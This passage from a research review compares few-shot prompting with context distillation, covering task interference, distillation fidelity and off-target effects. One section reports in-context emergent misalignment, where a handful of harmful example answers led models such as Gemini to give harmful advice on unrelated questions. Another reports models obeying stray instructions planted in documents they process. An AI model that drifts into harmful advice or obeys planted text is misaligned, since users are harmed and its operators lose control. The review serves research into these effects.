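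All three effects fit the formula. The examples may favour a wrong rule for labelling film reviews. They may favour the hypothesis that every text needs a one-word label, in which case the model might answer the refund email with "negative". If they show an assistant giving bad advice about money, they may favour the hypothesis that it gives bad advice about everything.

### Lower accuracy on the examples' own task

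Examples usually help. Ovcharov tested 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion weights on two tasks in Ukrainian: sorting news texts into seven topics and predicting the outcome of court cases. Among the ten models that gave usable answers, examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on the news and 3.4 points on the court cases. But Llama 3.3 70B lost accuracy on both tasks, by 2.5 points and 1 point, and Qwen3 14B lost half a point on the court cases.

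A natural explanation for such losses is that examples distort the model's internal state, and that more distortion does more harm. To test this, Ovcharov took the vector h at the position where the model gives its answer, and compared it with and without examples:

shift = 1 − cos(h_without, h_with)

The shift is zero when both vectors point the same way. A prompt with examples is five to eight times as long as one without, and length alone might move the vector. Ovcharov therefore added a control that replaces the examples with random text of the same length. Subtracting the shift that random text causes leaves the part due to the examples' content.

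In Llama 3.3 70B, the total shift was 0.319, and random text alone caused 0.252, or 79% of the shift. In Granite 8B, random text accounted for only 14%. Ovcharov's abstract attributes 40–79% of the shift to length, but the figures for individual models range from 11% to 79% and exceed 40% in only three of the 12 models.

The total shift correlated only weakly (0.20) with whether examples helped. The part due to content was more closely related to gains, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten models, or 0.50 without Granite. In this small sample, the models that shifted most in response to the examples' content tended to benefit most, which is the opposite of what the distortion explanation predicts. The control is limited, though, because it measures movement inside the model, and Ovcharov does not report how random text affected accuracy.

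Ovcharov then tried to show that the examples caused Llama's drop in accuracy. A masking test set the final token's attention to every example token to zero in all layers. Accuracy on the news task rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% with no examples. Ovcharov concludes that the examples harmed this model and that the longer prompt may have helped it.

A difference of a few answers is weak evidence for that conclusion. The task had 204 test texts, of which Llama got 119 right without examples, 114 with them and 121 with masking. The drop from 119 to 114 was not statistically significant. The examples could also still affect the result despite the masking, because the tokens of the news text came after them and could attend to them. Ovcharov ran the test on only one model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, and notes that the compression may have caused the problem. The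 result gives almost no indication of what would happen in a current frontier model.

Qiu and colleagues produced much larger losses on a task very similar to the film company's, in which a model labels sentences as positive or negative after seeing 32 labelled examples. They edited examples to reverse the sentiment and changed the labels to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, but replacing "can" with "can't" makes it negative.

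When all 32 examples were edited, with correct labels, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Replacing examples with neutral statements, such as that the sun rises in the east, did only mild harm, so the models had not simply lost track of the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the edits made reversal of sentiment look like part of the rule, and that the models then applied it to sentences without any reversal.

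The results for the largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models, from 2026, hardly changed in the same test. On hard logic puzzles, where the edits added distracting facts to the examples, Llama-3.1-8B lost 5.9 points and Qwen3.5-27B lost 0.5. A lopsided set of film reviews probably wouldn't affect a frontier model much, but a company that picks a small model to save money should test for this effect.

Strong models may also gain less from examples. The 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model solved 87.3% of the hard puzzles without examples and 85.9% with eight unedited ones. If the film company's model behaves similarly, the company can delete the 60 reviews instead of distilling them.

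### Disturbing a different task

In the most direct test of interference, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (*LLM Task Interference*, 2024) gave models six solved examples of one task and then a question from another. The table shows how accuracy changed compared with asking the question alone.

| Six examples of | Question about | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Abstract algebra | −10.4% | −7.6% | −19.3% | −22.6% |
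| Film-review labels | Abstract algebra | +1.8% | −9.2% | −13.1% | +12.2% |
| News summaries | Film-review labels | +0.1% | −1.0% | +1.8% | −0.8% |
| Abstract algebra | Film-review labels | −0.2% | +0.8% | −5.3% | +1.3% |

Performance on algebra suffered in most cases and performance on film reviews hardly changed, so easy tasks may be less vulnerable than hard ones. The margins of error are wide, around 11 points for GPT-3.5 after news summaries. Gupta and colleagues looked for what determines which tasks interfere with each other, but answer length explained nothing and the dissimilarity of the tasks explained little.

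Accuracy can hide some of the disturbance, because a model can change its answer from one wrong option to another. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measured how much the examples lowered the probability of the answer r* that the model would have given without them:

τ = average of log( P(r* | question) / P(r* | examples, question) )

When algebra questions followed film reviews, τ was 9.91 for Llama-2-7B, so the model's original answer typically became about 20,000 times less probable. For Mistral-7B, τ was only 0.83. The researchers could not calculate τ for the two GPT models because they could not obtain those models' probabilities.

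The measured size of the effect depends on the baseline. *Multimodal Task Interference*, a 2026 study of models that process images as well as text, compares examples of the wrong task with examples of the right one. It argues against using an empty prompt as the baseline because an empty prompt differs in length as well as in task. Its comparison controls for length, but the damage it measures includes the loss of the help that the right examples would have given. The film company can leave its examples out of an email request, so the empty prompt is the better comparison for its decision. To learn why a loss occurs, it could add a third condition with random text of the same length as the examples and count correct answers, which Ovcharov did not do.

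Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, studied interference under tighter control by training small transformers from scratch on numerical examples instead of words. Each input x had two coordinates, and the output followed either a linear rule, y = x·w, or a quadratic rule that squared the coordinates first. The weights w were new in every sequence, so the model had to work them out from the examples. At test time, they showed the model up to 20 linear examples, then up to 20 quadratic ones, and asked for a quadratic prediction.

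More linear examples raised the error, and more quadratic examples lowered it again, though each one helped less than the one before. Models trained on a random mix recovered slowest, and those trained first on linear and then only on quadratic functions recovered fastest. The fast recovery is less impressive because these models had partly forgotten linear functions and did poorly when the order of the test was reversed.

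None of these models was trained on sequences in which the rule changes partway through. Ordinary language models are trained on many texts that change subject halfway, so they have surely had more practice at dropping an old pattern. Rød and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not quantify interference in frontier models. The results do show that interference can occur without any ambiguity of language, purely because a model has inferred a rule and is slow to abandon it.

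*In-context Interference in Chat-based Large Language Models* (Coleman, Hurtado and Lomonaco, 2023), an earlier and often cited paper, tested memory more than tasks. Vicuna-13B answered questions about two-sentence stories describing where people had gone. It answered every question correctly when it saw one story at a time, but only about 75% with eight stories in its context window. Summarising the older stories did not help, while deleting all but six kept accuracy stable. The result is weak evidence about whether film reviews in a prompt would disturb an unrelated email task, because the stories were all of the same kind and the model had to pick one fact out of several similar ones. Current models also handle far longer texts.

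Most of the evidence on newer models comes from tests with irrelevant text other than worked examples. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) put unrelated chat histories in front of questions from 11 benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 62.5, and the open model gpt-oss-120b's fell from 72.0 to 54.9. Gemini's score fell from 87.7 to 83.3 on competition mathematics, but from 74.8 to 40.0 on tasks where it used software tools to serve a shop's customers. The film company's emails are much closer to customer service than to mathematics, so irrelevant text in the prompt may harm them more than the average suggests.

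*Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models on programming. Seven coding agents worked through 200 tasks, once without interruption and once interrupted by parts of four other unfinished tasks. Each task had its own copy of the code, so the agents could not overwrite their earlier work when they switched. Interruptions lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5% to 41.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.5% to 38.0%.

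These agents had to pick up a half-finished task after a very long session, so the loss includes forgotten progress as well as confusion between tasks. Reading 60 film reviews and then one email is a far easier job. The study does show that unrelated text in the context window can still disturb 2026 models. It doesn't measure how much a short few-shot prompt would disturb them. To find that out, the company would have to run its emails with and without the examples.

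### Shifting general conduct

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour across many subjects after a model is shown bad examples in one narrow subject. Researchers first observed it after fine-tuning. Afonin and colleagues (2026) then found that examples in a prompt can also cause it, without changing the weights. They explained it as a conflict between the model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context. They also found that telling the model to prioritise the context made the misalignment worse.

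Such a prompt contains harmful text and also invites the model to continue it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two features. They used sets of eight harmful answers, either risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. One condition presented the answers as an assistant's replies to users, followed by a new question and an open space for the assistant's next reply. The other presented the same answers, word for word, as excerpts from documents to consult. They asked 64 broad questions, most of them unrelated to money or sport. A second model scored the responses, and a response counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

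| Model | Content of the examples | Misaligned answers after examples | After the same text as documents | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Financial advice | 30.6% | 0.6% | 640 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 640 |
| Grok 4.1 | Financial advice | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0% | 128 |
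| Kimi K2.5 | Financial advice | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | Financial advice, false beliefs | 0% | 0% | 32 |

When one user asked for advice about feeling isolated after moving abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home if the prompt contained the harmful examples, but suggested learning a few phrases of the language and getting to know people if the same text was in document form. Gemini's rates stayed at about 30% when Liu and colleagues left out every question related to money, danger, health or crime. People who judged the answers without knowing which condition they came from found almost the same difference.

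Adding an instruction to continue in the same style as the financial documents raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to 68%. The instruction had no effect when the documents contained sensible advice of the same length. Questions and answers labelled as negative examples also had no effect. The misaligned answers therefore required both bad content and a reason for the model to treat it as its own behaviour, which fits the idea that the model infers what kind of assistant it is supposed to be.

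A few-shot prompt always supplies the second ingredient, because its purpose is to have the model continue a pattern. A system message that told Gemini to treat the text as untrusted evidence cut the rate from 40–56% to zero, but a company cannot use that defence on examples it wants the model to follow, so it has to make sure their content is sound. This effect should hardly concern the film company, because correct labels on film reviews give the model no bad conduct to copy. It would concern a company whose examples show an assistant flattering gullible customers. Examples that merely stated false beliefs also made about 16% of Gemini's answers misaligned.

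Few examples are needed. In a smaller test with one set of financial advice, Gemini's rate was about 41% with two examples, stayed near 40% with eight and fell to 8% with 64, while refusals became more common. A long prompt may therefore be safer than a short one, though the decline could have other causes because the test used only one set of examples.

Liu and colleagues tested leading models of 2026, so in that respect their results transfer better than the others. But the models differed so much that a result for one may not hold for its successor or a competitor. The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are also limited evidence, since a true rate of up to about 9% could still produce no misaligned answers among 32.

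Lee and colleagues go further and claim that even random, harmless text can cause emergent misalignment, but the figures they cite do not fit this claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a test of social bias fell from 94.0% to 60.5% after text designed to resemble the question and mislead the model. After a random chat history, the score was 84.0%. A lower score on a multiple-choice test of bias could also mean that the model got confused, rather than that its conduct changed.

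### Whether larger models resist better

One reply is that interference will fade as models grow. Askell and colleagues found an early sign of this in 2021, when an assistant prompt unrelated to programming made their small models worse at coding tests but made their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better. Qiu and colleagues' results also suggest this. In Lee and colleagues' tests, an unrelated chat history lowered the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 20% and that of a 30-billion-parameter one by 16%.

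The opposite can happen when the irrelevant text looks like an instruction. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate, edit or otherwise process documents that each contained three stray notes, such as a reminder to revise a paragraph. A model passed only if it did the task correctly and ignored all three notes. Among Qwen3 models answering without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest (0.6 billion weights) to 38% for the largest (235 billion). Su and colleagues think larger models over-interpret text and treat parts of it as instructions that nobody meant for them. Reasoning before answering helped the largest model but hurt those with up to about 32 billion weights, except for one with a different design.

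Size does not protect a model's behaviour either. Liu and colleagues found almost no misalignment in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model, gave misaligned answers nearly a third of the time. A few examples can mislead a model in this way only if it is good at picking up implied behaviour. Larger models are probably better at ignoring plainly irrelevant text, but few-shot examples are meant to be imitated, so greater ability can either reduce or increase their effect on unrelated answers.

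### Leaving the examples out

A more dependable solution is to send examples only with the queries that need them. The film company's software can already tell reviews from emails, so it can send them in separate requests, which rules out interference regardless of the model's size.

Where software cannot tell the tasks apart, another model can sort the requests. Chang and colleagues built a router that assigns each message to a task and passes on only the history related to it, or the whole history if it is not confident enough. With interruptions, the router raised the share of tasks DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved from 31.5% to 42.5%. Adding short summaries of each task's progress brought it to 47.0%, about the same as without interruptions. GLM-5.3, whose score had dropped less, improved from 43.0% to 48.5%.

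Routing does not help if the examples lower accuracy on their own task. In that case the company has to improve them or drop them. Routing also does not help when one message mixes tasks, as when a customer reviews a film and demands a refund in the same email, or when a prompt is meant for every query. Askell and colleagues wanted their assistant to be polite and honest whatever the subject, so leaving the conversations out of coding requests would have defeated the prompt's purpose.

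## How faithfully a distilled model reproduces the prompt

A prompt meant for every query is a natural candidate for distillation, because routing can't confine it to some requests. The developer then needs to know how much of the prompt's effect survives the training. One simple measure compares three scores on the queries the prompt was written for:

share of the gain kept = (student − base) / (prompted − base)

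Here "base" is the original model without the prompt. If the 60 examples raise its accuracy for the film company from 80% to 90%, and the student reaches 88% without them, the student has kept 8 of the 10 percentage points gained, or 80%.

### Results from 2021 and 2022

Askell and colleagues distilled their 4,600-word prompt of 14 conversations and compared the result with the prompted model. To measure toxicity, they had models continue 1,000 pieces of text, half of them labelled toxic, and scored the continuations with an automatic detector. Without the prompt or distillation, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones. The prompt and the distilled version both lowered toxicity, by about the same amount in the larger models.

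Contractors chatted with the prompted and distilled models at once and picked the more helpful and honest reply. They preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues call weak evidence that distillation made the model somewhat worse. The test is also not very sensitive, because the same contractors could hardly tell a 13-billion-parameter model from one four times its size.

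Snell and colleagues tested a model with 11 billion weights on ten language tasks. The teacher's prompt contained a description of the task, two good examples and two bad ones, while the student was given only the raw input. Distillation raised the student's score on Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, from 9.0 to 34.7, while the teacher scored 43.4. This closed about 75% of the initial gap, and the student processed 11.1 times fewer tokens than the teacher.

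Their experiment on translating questions into SQL is closer to ordinary few-shot prompting. The table shows the percentage of queries that matched the reference.

| | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the examples in its prompt | 27.7 | 28.2 |
| Student before distillation | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Student after distillation | 22.1 | 27.9 |
| Model fine-tuned directly on the examples | 13.4 | 18.9 |

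The student kept 80% of the gain from four examples and 99% of the gain from eight. Going from four examples to eight raised the teacher's score by only half a point but the student's by almost six.

For databases whose descriptions left room for only four examples, Snell and colleagues distilled random sets of four examples drawn from a pool of eight. Accuracy rose from 14.2% (±0.8) to 16.2% (±0.6). The student still had four examples in its prompt, so distillation supplemented the prompt rather than replacing it.

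Results varied more when the student had to answer without written reasoning. One small model could add numbers of up to eight digits with 93% accuracy by writing out its working. After distillation, it gave the answer directly with 95% accuracy, up from zero. The 11-billion-weight model, which also had to retain its other skills, improved only from 1% to 17%. If the film company's examples show a paragraph of reasoning before each label, the company should test whether the student can label accurately without writing that reasoning.

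### Students that score higher than the prompted model

Ye and colleagues reported better results in February 2026. Their prompts for mathematics and two text games were lists of lessons that a model had drawn from earlier attempts. For medical questions and recognising harmful statements, they used system prompts written by an optimiser. In the table, "older distillation" means teacher-written text with forward KL. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, and is used here to check whether training damaged an unrelated skill. Ye and colleagues reported it only for mathematics and the games.

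| Task and model | Base | Prompted | Older distillation | On-policy distillation | IF-Eval: base / older / on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 | 81.3 / 80.4 / 80.8 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 67.3 / 65.4 / 66.7 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 | 82.8 / 82.3 / 82.4 |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 | – |
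| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 | – |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 | – |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 | – |

Both kinds of distillation beat the prompted model in every row. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the student's training on problems that the prompted model was not given. In the mathematics experiment, those problems came without correct answers, so the benefit must come from the training itself. A prompted model may apply a lesson well to one problem and fail to apply it to the next. The student fits a single set of weights to the teacher's predictions on thousands of problems, which could average out some of those failures.

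Training can also easily correct the format of a model's answers. The smaller Llama model scored 30.7% on the yes-or-no safety questions, which is worse than guessing, probably because it often failed to answer in the required format.

Part of the on-policy student's lead on mathematics and games may be luck. Ye and colleagues saved each student every two steps over 50 steps of training and reported the version with the highest test accuracy, which gave each student about 25 chances to score well. The game tests had 128 boards, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.4 points, and the on-policy student led by 5.5 points on Sokoban.

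Wang and colleagues later ran much the same experiments using Ye and colleagues' code and data, along with their system prompts for the Llama models. They averaged the last three saved versions instead of picking the best one. The teacher and student started as the same model in 12 of their configurations, and the student beat the prompted original in only two of those.

In the medical results for Llama-3.1-8B, the students scored nearly the same in both papers, 76.7% in Ye and colleagues' and 77.1% in Wang and colleagues'. The prompted model that served as teacher scored 72.2% in the first paper and 79.2% in the second, so whether the student beat its teacher depended on how well the researchers got the teacher to perform. Wang and colleagues' student kept 84% of the gain from prompting, close to what Snell and colleagues found.

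Distillation can also lower a model's score when the prompt barely helps. The optimiser's medical prompt for Qwen3-8B was "You are a helpful assistant", which raised accuracy by 0.2 points. After on-policy distillation, the student scored about two points below the model it had started from.

Some gains from distillation depend on information that no fixed prompt contains. *UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used on-policy distillation to raise a 7-billion-weight model's average on six benchmarks from 67.9 to 73.3, but the teacher saw the correct answer to each training question. The result is a good reason to train on correct answers if the company has them, but it is little evidence of how well a student copies a fixed set of examples.

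### Equal accuracy with different answers

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fidelity, which is how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, from accuracy on new inputs. A student that matched its teacher perfectly could not outperform it, so a student that does outperform its teacher has improved on the prompt rather than reproduced it.

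Suppose the prompted teacher labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and the student labels 92 correctly. The two models disagree on only two reviews if all eight of the student's errors are also errors of the teacher, but on 18 if they have no errors in common. Even two models that both score 90% can disagree on as many as 20 reviews.

Stanton and colleagues measured fidelity, or how closely a student matches its teacher, by distilling an image classifier into a network with the same architecture. As they added artificial images to the training data, the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate. They also found low fidelity in classifying the sentiment of IMDB film reviews. Their students started from fresh weights, whereas context distillation usually starts from the teacher's own, so a model with a distilled prompt should match its teacher more closely. In language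 models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance.

A student that is more accurate than the prompted model is an improvement if the company only wants correct labels. But if the company has spent months testing the prompted model, and customers rely on how that model treats lukewarm reviews, every changed label needs checking. Accuracy figures like those of Ye and colleagues don't show how many labels would change. The company can find out by running a thousand new reviews through both models and reading the ones they label differently. It should also compare probabilities if, for instance, its software passes uncertain reviews to a person. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that developers should treat distillation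 as lossy and report the losses that matter for the intended use.

### Behaviour the model never shows without the prompt

How much of a prompt's effect survives distillation also depends on how often the model already succeeds without the prompt. In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt mathematics problems 128 times each and sorted the problems by success rate. They then gave the teacher hints based on the model's own attempt and a reference solution.

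On problems that the model already solved more than 60% of the time, on-policy distillation kept a substantial part of the gain from the hints and beat training on teacher-written text. It lost that lead on harder problems. When all 128 attempts at a problem had failed, on-policy distillation helped only marginally, while teacher-written text still helped a great deal. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern on 100 problems that neither student had trained on.

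They attribute this to the order in which a student can learn. In on-policy distillation, the teacher only scores text the student generates, so it can't usefully correct the end of an answer until the student has started producing the beginning. To test this, they taught a model invented facts with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. The model quickly learned answers of every length when trained on teacher-written text, but when trained on its own text it learned the shortest first and the longest last.

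Piskorz and colleagues' student largely did not follow the instruction to reason in Spanish, probably for a similar reason. This matters little for one-word labels because they are so short, but a prompt whose examples show a long report in an unusual format could lose much of its effect. Hao and colleagues address the problem by letting the student write, finding the passage where it goes wrong, and having the teacher rewrite only that passage. This raised Qwen3-8B's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 31.8 to 48.0, while the best of the other methods they tried reached 42.4.

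### Losses in models that reason at length

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that distillation can make a reasoning model worse. They trained five models that write long chains of thought. Each model's teacher was a copy of itself with the full solution to each problem in its prompt. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell for all five models. The worst drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%, and the smallest was 0.8 percentage points.

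The loss appeared mainly when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. With a limit of 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, they did as well as the originals or worse, and their answers were considerably shorter.

A teacher that has been given the solution does not need to express doubt. When a student wrote "But wait" in the middle of a wrong argument, the teacher gave those words a much lower probability than the student had, so training discouraged them. Training also discouraged some second thoughts in an answer that turned out to be correct. In one comparison, the frequency of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 2.54 per thousand tokens. The student had copied the teacher's confidence without having the solution that justified it. Kaur and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for the drop in accuracy but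 do not claim to have shown that it was the cause.

Other tests suggest that the solution in the teacher's prompt causes the problem. A larger teacher without the solution raised the smallest model's accuracy from 37.2% to 39.2%, but the same teacher with the solution lowered it to 35.0%. Giving the teacher only the final answer hurt accuracy less.

Unlike these solutions, a few-shot prompt is the same for every query and doesn't contain the answer. Ye et al. and Wang et al. also distilled fixed guidance into reasoning models, allowing up to 16,384 tokens per answer in training, and mathematics scores rose. Fixed examples are therefore less likely to cause this loss. The risk would be higher if software picked solved examples that nearly gave away the answer to each training query, or if the examples showed short, confident reasoning that works only on easy cases.

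### When the prompt comes back

A student that has learned the examples should presumably behave the same if older software still includes them in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this in 14 configurations covering medical and safety questions, games and mathematics. In eight, restoring the original prompt lowered accuracy and made the student miss questions it had answered correctly without the prompt. In most of the others, the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student had not fully learned it.

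Llama-3.2-3B had one of the clearest losses when the prompt was added back after distillation. Before distillation, the medical prompt raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After distillation, it scored 74.8% without the prompt and only 65.3% with it. Adding the prompt made 15.7% of its correct unprompted answers wrong, a measure Wang and colleagues call "harm". For two other models, accuracy on the safety questions fell by only 1.1 points.

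Harm reached 41.2% in one of the games, but that figure is harder to interpret because the models chose their moves partly at random and played each board once in each condition. A model that won half its games by chance would show harm of about 50% even if the prompt had no effect. The medical and safety figures don't have this problem, because there the model always chose its most probable token.

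The training loss allows this degradation because it leaves out the student's predictions with the prompt:

L = KL( student(y | x) ‖ teacher(y | x, c) )

where x is the query, c the prompt and y the answer. The prompted student's predictions can therefore drift as the weights change.

The examples' effect could be applied twice if the distilled model is also given the prompt. Suppose the examples lower the log-odds of "positive" by 2 for every review. A fairly warm review starts at 3, a 95% probability of "positive", and the prompt lowers it to 1, or 73%. A perfectly distilled student also gives 1 without the prompt, so its loss is zero. If adding the examples back lowers the log-odds by another 2, the result is −1, or 27%, and the label flips to "negative".

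Wang and colleagues' consistency term, No-Context Anchoring, adds the missing comparison, with the unprompted predictions as a fixed reference:

L_total = L + β × KL( student(y | x) ‖ student(y | x, c) )

The new term has weight β, usually 0.5. On average, restoring the prompt can change the probability of a correct answer by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the term's size measured over whole answers. A KL of 0.02 therefore allows a change of at most 10 percentage points.

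The term reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, and by an average of 7.2 points across all 14. For Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, harm fell from 15.7% to 1.6%, and accuracy with the prompt restored rose from 65.3% to 75.3%. Accuracy without the prompt hardly changed. Wang and colleagues also tried training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt. In their test, on a larger Llama model, accuracy with the prompt dropped to about 66% early in training and then recovered slowly.

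Anchoring hurts when the student could still benefit from the prompt. In one version of Frozen Lake, an ordinarily distilled student won 73.4% of games without the prompt and 86.5% with it. A student trained with the extra anchoring term learned to ignore the prompt's advice, and won 74.5% without the prompt and 70.1% with it.

Each configuration used a single training run, so the smaller differences may not replicate. An easier precaution for the film company is to have its software strip the old examples from any request to the distilled model. Anchoring would be more useful to a company whose customers write their own prompts, but Wang and colleagues mostly tested putting the exact distilled text back into the prompt, and a customer's version would differ from that text.

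## Whether distilled behaviour stays where it was wanted

Even if the student closely matches the prompted teacher on film reviews, the company still has to check how it answers customers' emails. Once the examples are out of the context window, they can't draw attention away from an email or suggest that it needs a one-word label. But distillation changes weights that the model uses for every request, so it can still affect the replies. The effect depends largely on which texts the company trained on, and on whether the teacher's prompt included the examples when it processed those texts.

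### What the loss leaves open

Context distillation minimises an average over a set of training inputs D:

L(θ) = E over x in D [ KL( p₀(· | C, x) ‖ p_θ(· | x) ) ]

Here p₀ is the original model, C the 60 examples and p_θ the student. An email affects this loss only if D contains emails. Suppose the original model opens its reply to a refund request with a bare label such as "negative" 0.1% of the time, and the 60 examples raise this to 5%. The company could train in three ways:

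| Training inputs | What the teacher sees before an email | Student's target for a bare label |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews and emails | The 60 examples | 5% |
| Reviews only | – | None |
| Reviews and emails | Nothing | 0.1% |

In the first row, a perfect student copies the interference along with the labelling. Askell and colleagues trained this way, putting their 14 conversations before ordinary web pages, and Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used the same method. This suited them because they wanted the prompt to affect everything. Zheng and colleagues show that the problem can accumulate. If a developer distils several texts into the same weights, one after another, and each round works perfectly, the final model answers as the original would with all the texts in its window, including the irrelevant ones.

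In the second row, the loss is the same whatever the student does with emails. The student may still answer them well, because it starts from the original weights and may barely change on texts far from its training data. How much it changes also depends on the training method. Ye and colleagues' on-policy students followed instructions better than students trained on teacher-written text, though neither group was trained on instruction following. *RAISED* (2026), which trains AI agents to resist instructions planted in the material they read, compared three training objectives on the same data. Ordinary fine-tuning and a method based on preferred answers both shifted the model's predictions on harmless inputs that it had not trained on, while self-distillation kept them close to the original. Self-distillation may change the model less because its targets come from the model itself.

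A trained behaviour can also spread to system prompts that weren't used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small models to work the word "Goblin" into their answers. All the training examples had the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". After training, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and in 39.4% under other system prompts.

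Across 120 fine-tuned models, the trained behaviour tended to stay more confined to the training prompt when that prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B). Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona that influences the model's behaviour in every context, so that training close to it changes behaviour everywhere. Their experiments used ordinary fine-tuning, but the finding suggests a difficulty for context distillation, which aims to make a behaviour appear with little or no prompt. A short, unusual marker in the student's prompt might keep the behaviour more confined than an empty prompt would.

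Limiting the size of the update does not reliably replace choosing the inputs. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that low-rank adapters and weight decay, which both restrict how training changes the weights, made little difference to how far a trained trait spread to other subjects. Training only the model's later layers reduced the spread more.

### The task-number experiment

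An experiment by Snell and colleagues shows how the choice of inputs can decide what a student learns. They replaced the instruction for each of four classification tasks with a number and ran a first round of distillation. They then shuffled the numbers and distilled again to see whether the new assignment would replace the old one.

They compared mixed inputs, in which every number appeared with texts from all four tasks, with separate inputs for each number. Then they tested each student with the right number for a text and with a wrong one. A student that obeys the number should do badly on the text's usual task when the number calls for a different one. Snell and colleagues report these accuracies:

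| | Right number | Wrong number (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the full instruction | 81% | – |
| Student before distillation | 49% | 48% |
| After distillation on separate inputs | 68% | 61% |
| After distillation on mixed inputs | 70% | 16% |

With separate inputs, the student could ignore the number and go by the kind of text. The 61% suggests it relied heavily on this shortcut.

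When the tasks are mixed, the same review appears after "[0]", where the teacher labels its sentiment, and after "[1]", where the teacher says whether it is about sport. A student that takes the shortcut of always labelling sentiment gets the second case wrong, and training corrects it. The student learns when not to label sentiment because its training data includes texts that look like the task but require a different answer.

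The two students scored 68% and 70% when tested with the right number, so that test would not have revealed the problem. The film company could make the same mistake by testing its student only on reviews it is supposed to label. If all its training inputs were reviews, the student may have learned to label any review, even when a customer asks for a translation of one.

### Trained caches and unrelated questions

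The fullest test of off-target change so far concerns detachable memories. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Cartridges++*, a study from Apple, examined Cartridges, the short KV caches that training fits to conversations about a document. They point out that this training is one-sided, because it includes no queries on other subjects. For a document x and its trained cache Z, they set out two requirements:

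R⁺ = E over q in Q⁺ [ 𝔇( p(· | x, q) , p(· | Z, q) ) ]

R⁻ = E over q in Q⁻ [ 𝔇( p(· | q) , p(· | Z, q) ) ]

Q⁺ contains queries about the document and Q⁻ all others, while 𝔇 measures the distance between two distributions, as KL divergence does. R⁺ is small if the model with the cache answers questions about the document as it would with the full text. R⁻ is small if, on other subjects, it answers as though it had no document at all. Since an irrelevant full text can also disturb a model, Laguna and colleagues compare R⁻ with the disturbance that the full text causes:

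R⁻ for the full text = E over q in Q⁻ [ 𝔇( p(· | q) , p(· | x, q) ) ]

A cache that met both requirements would be better than the prompt it replaces, because it would keep the prompt's benefit without its interference. Training on Q⁺ alone optimises only for the benefit.

Laguna and colleagues used small Qwen and Gemma models and four sources of text: 16 research papers, ten patients' records, a Kalamang grammar book with other language materials, and 20 separate articles and stories. With a cache loaded, they tested the models on material that had nothing to do with the text:

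- **General knowledge:** 1,500 multiple-choice questions from versions of the MMLU test.
- **Instruction following:** 541 requests with rules that a program can check, such as using no commas.
- **Contamination:** a judging model read the reasoning behind the 1,500 answers. It flagged an answer that invented a quotation from the document or claimed that the document supplied the answer. Mentioning the document only to dismiss it did not count.

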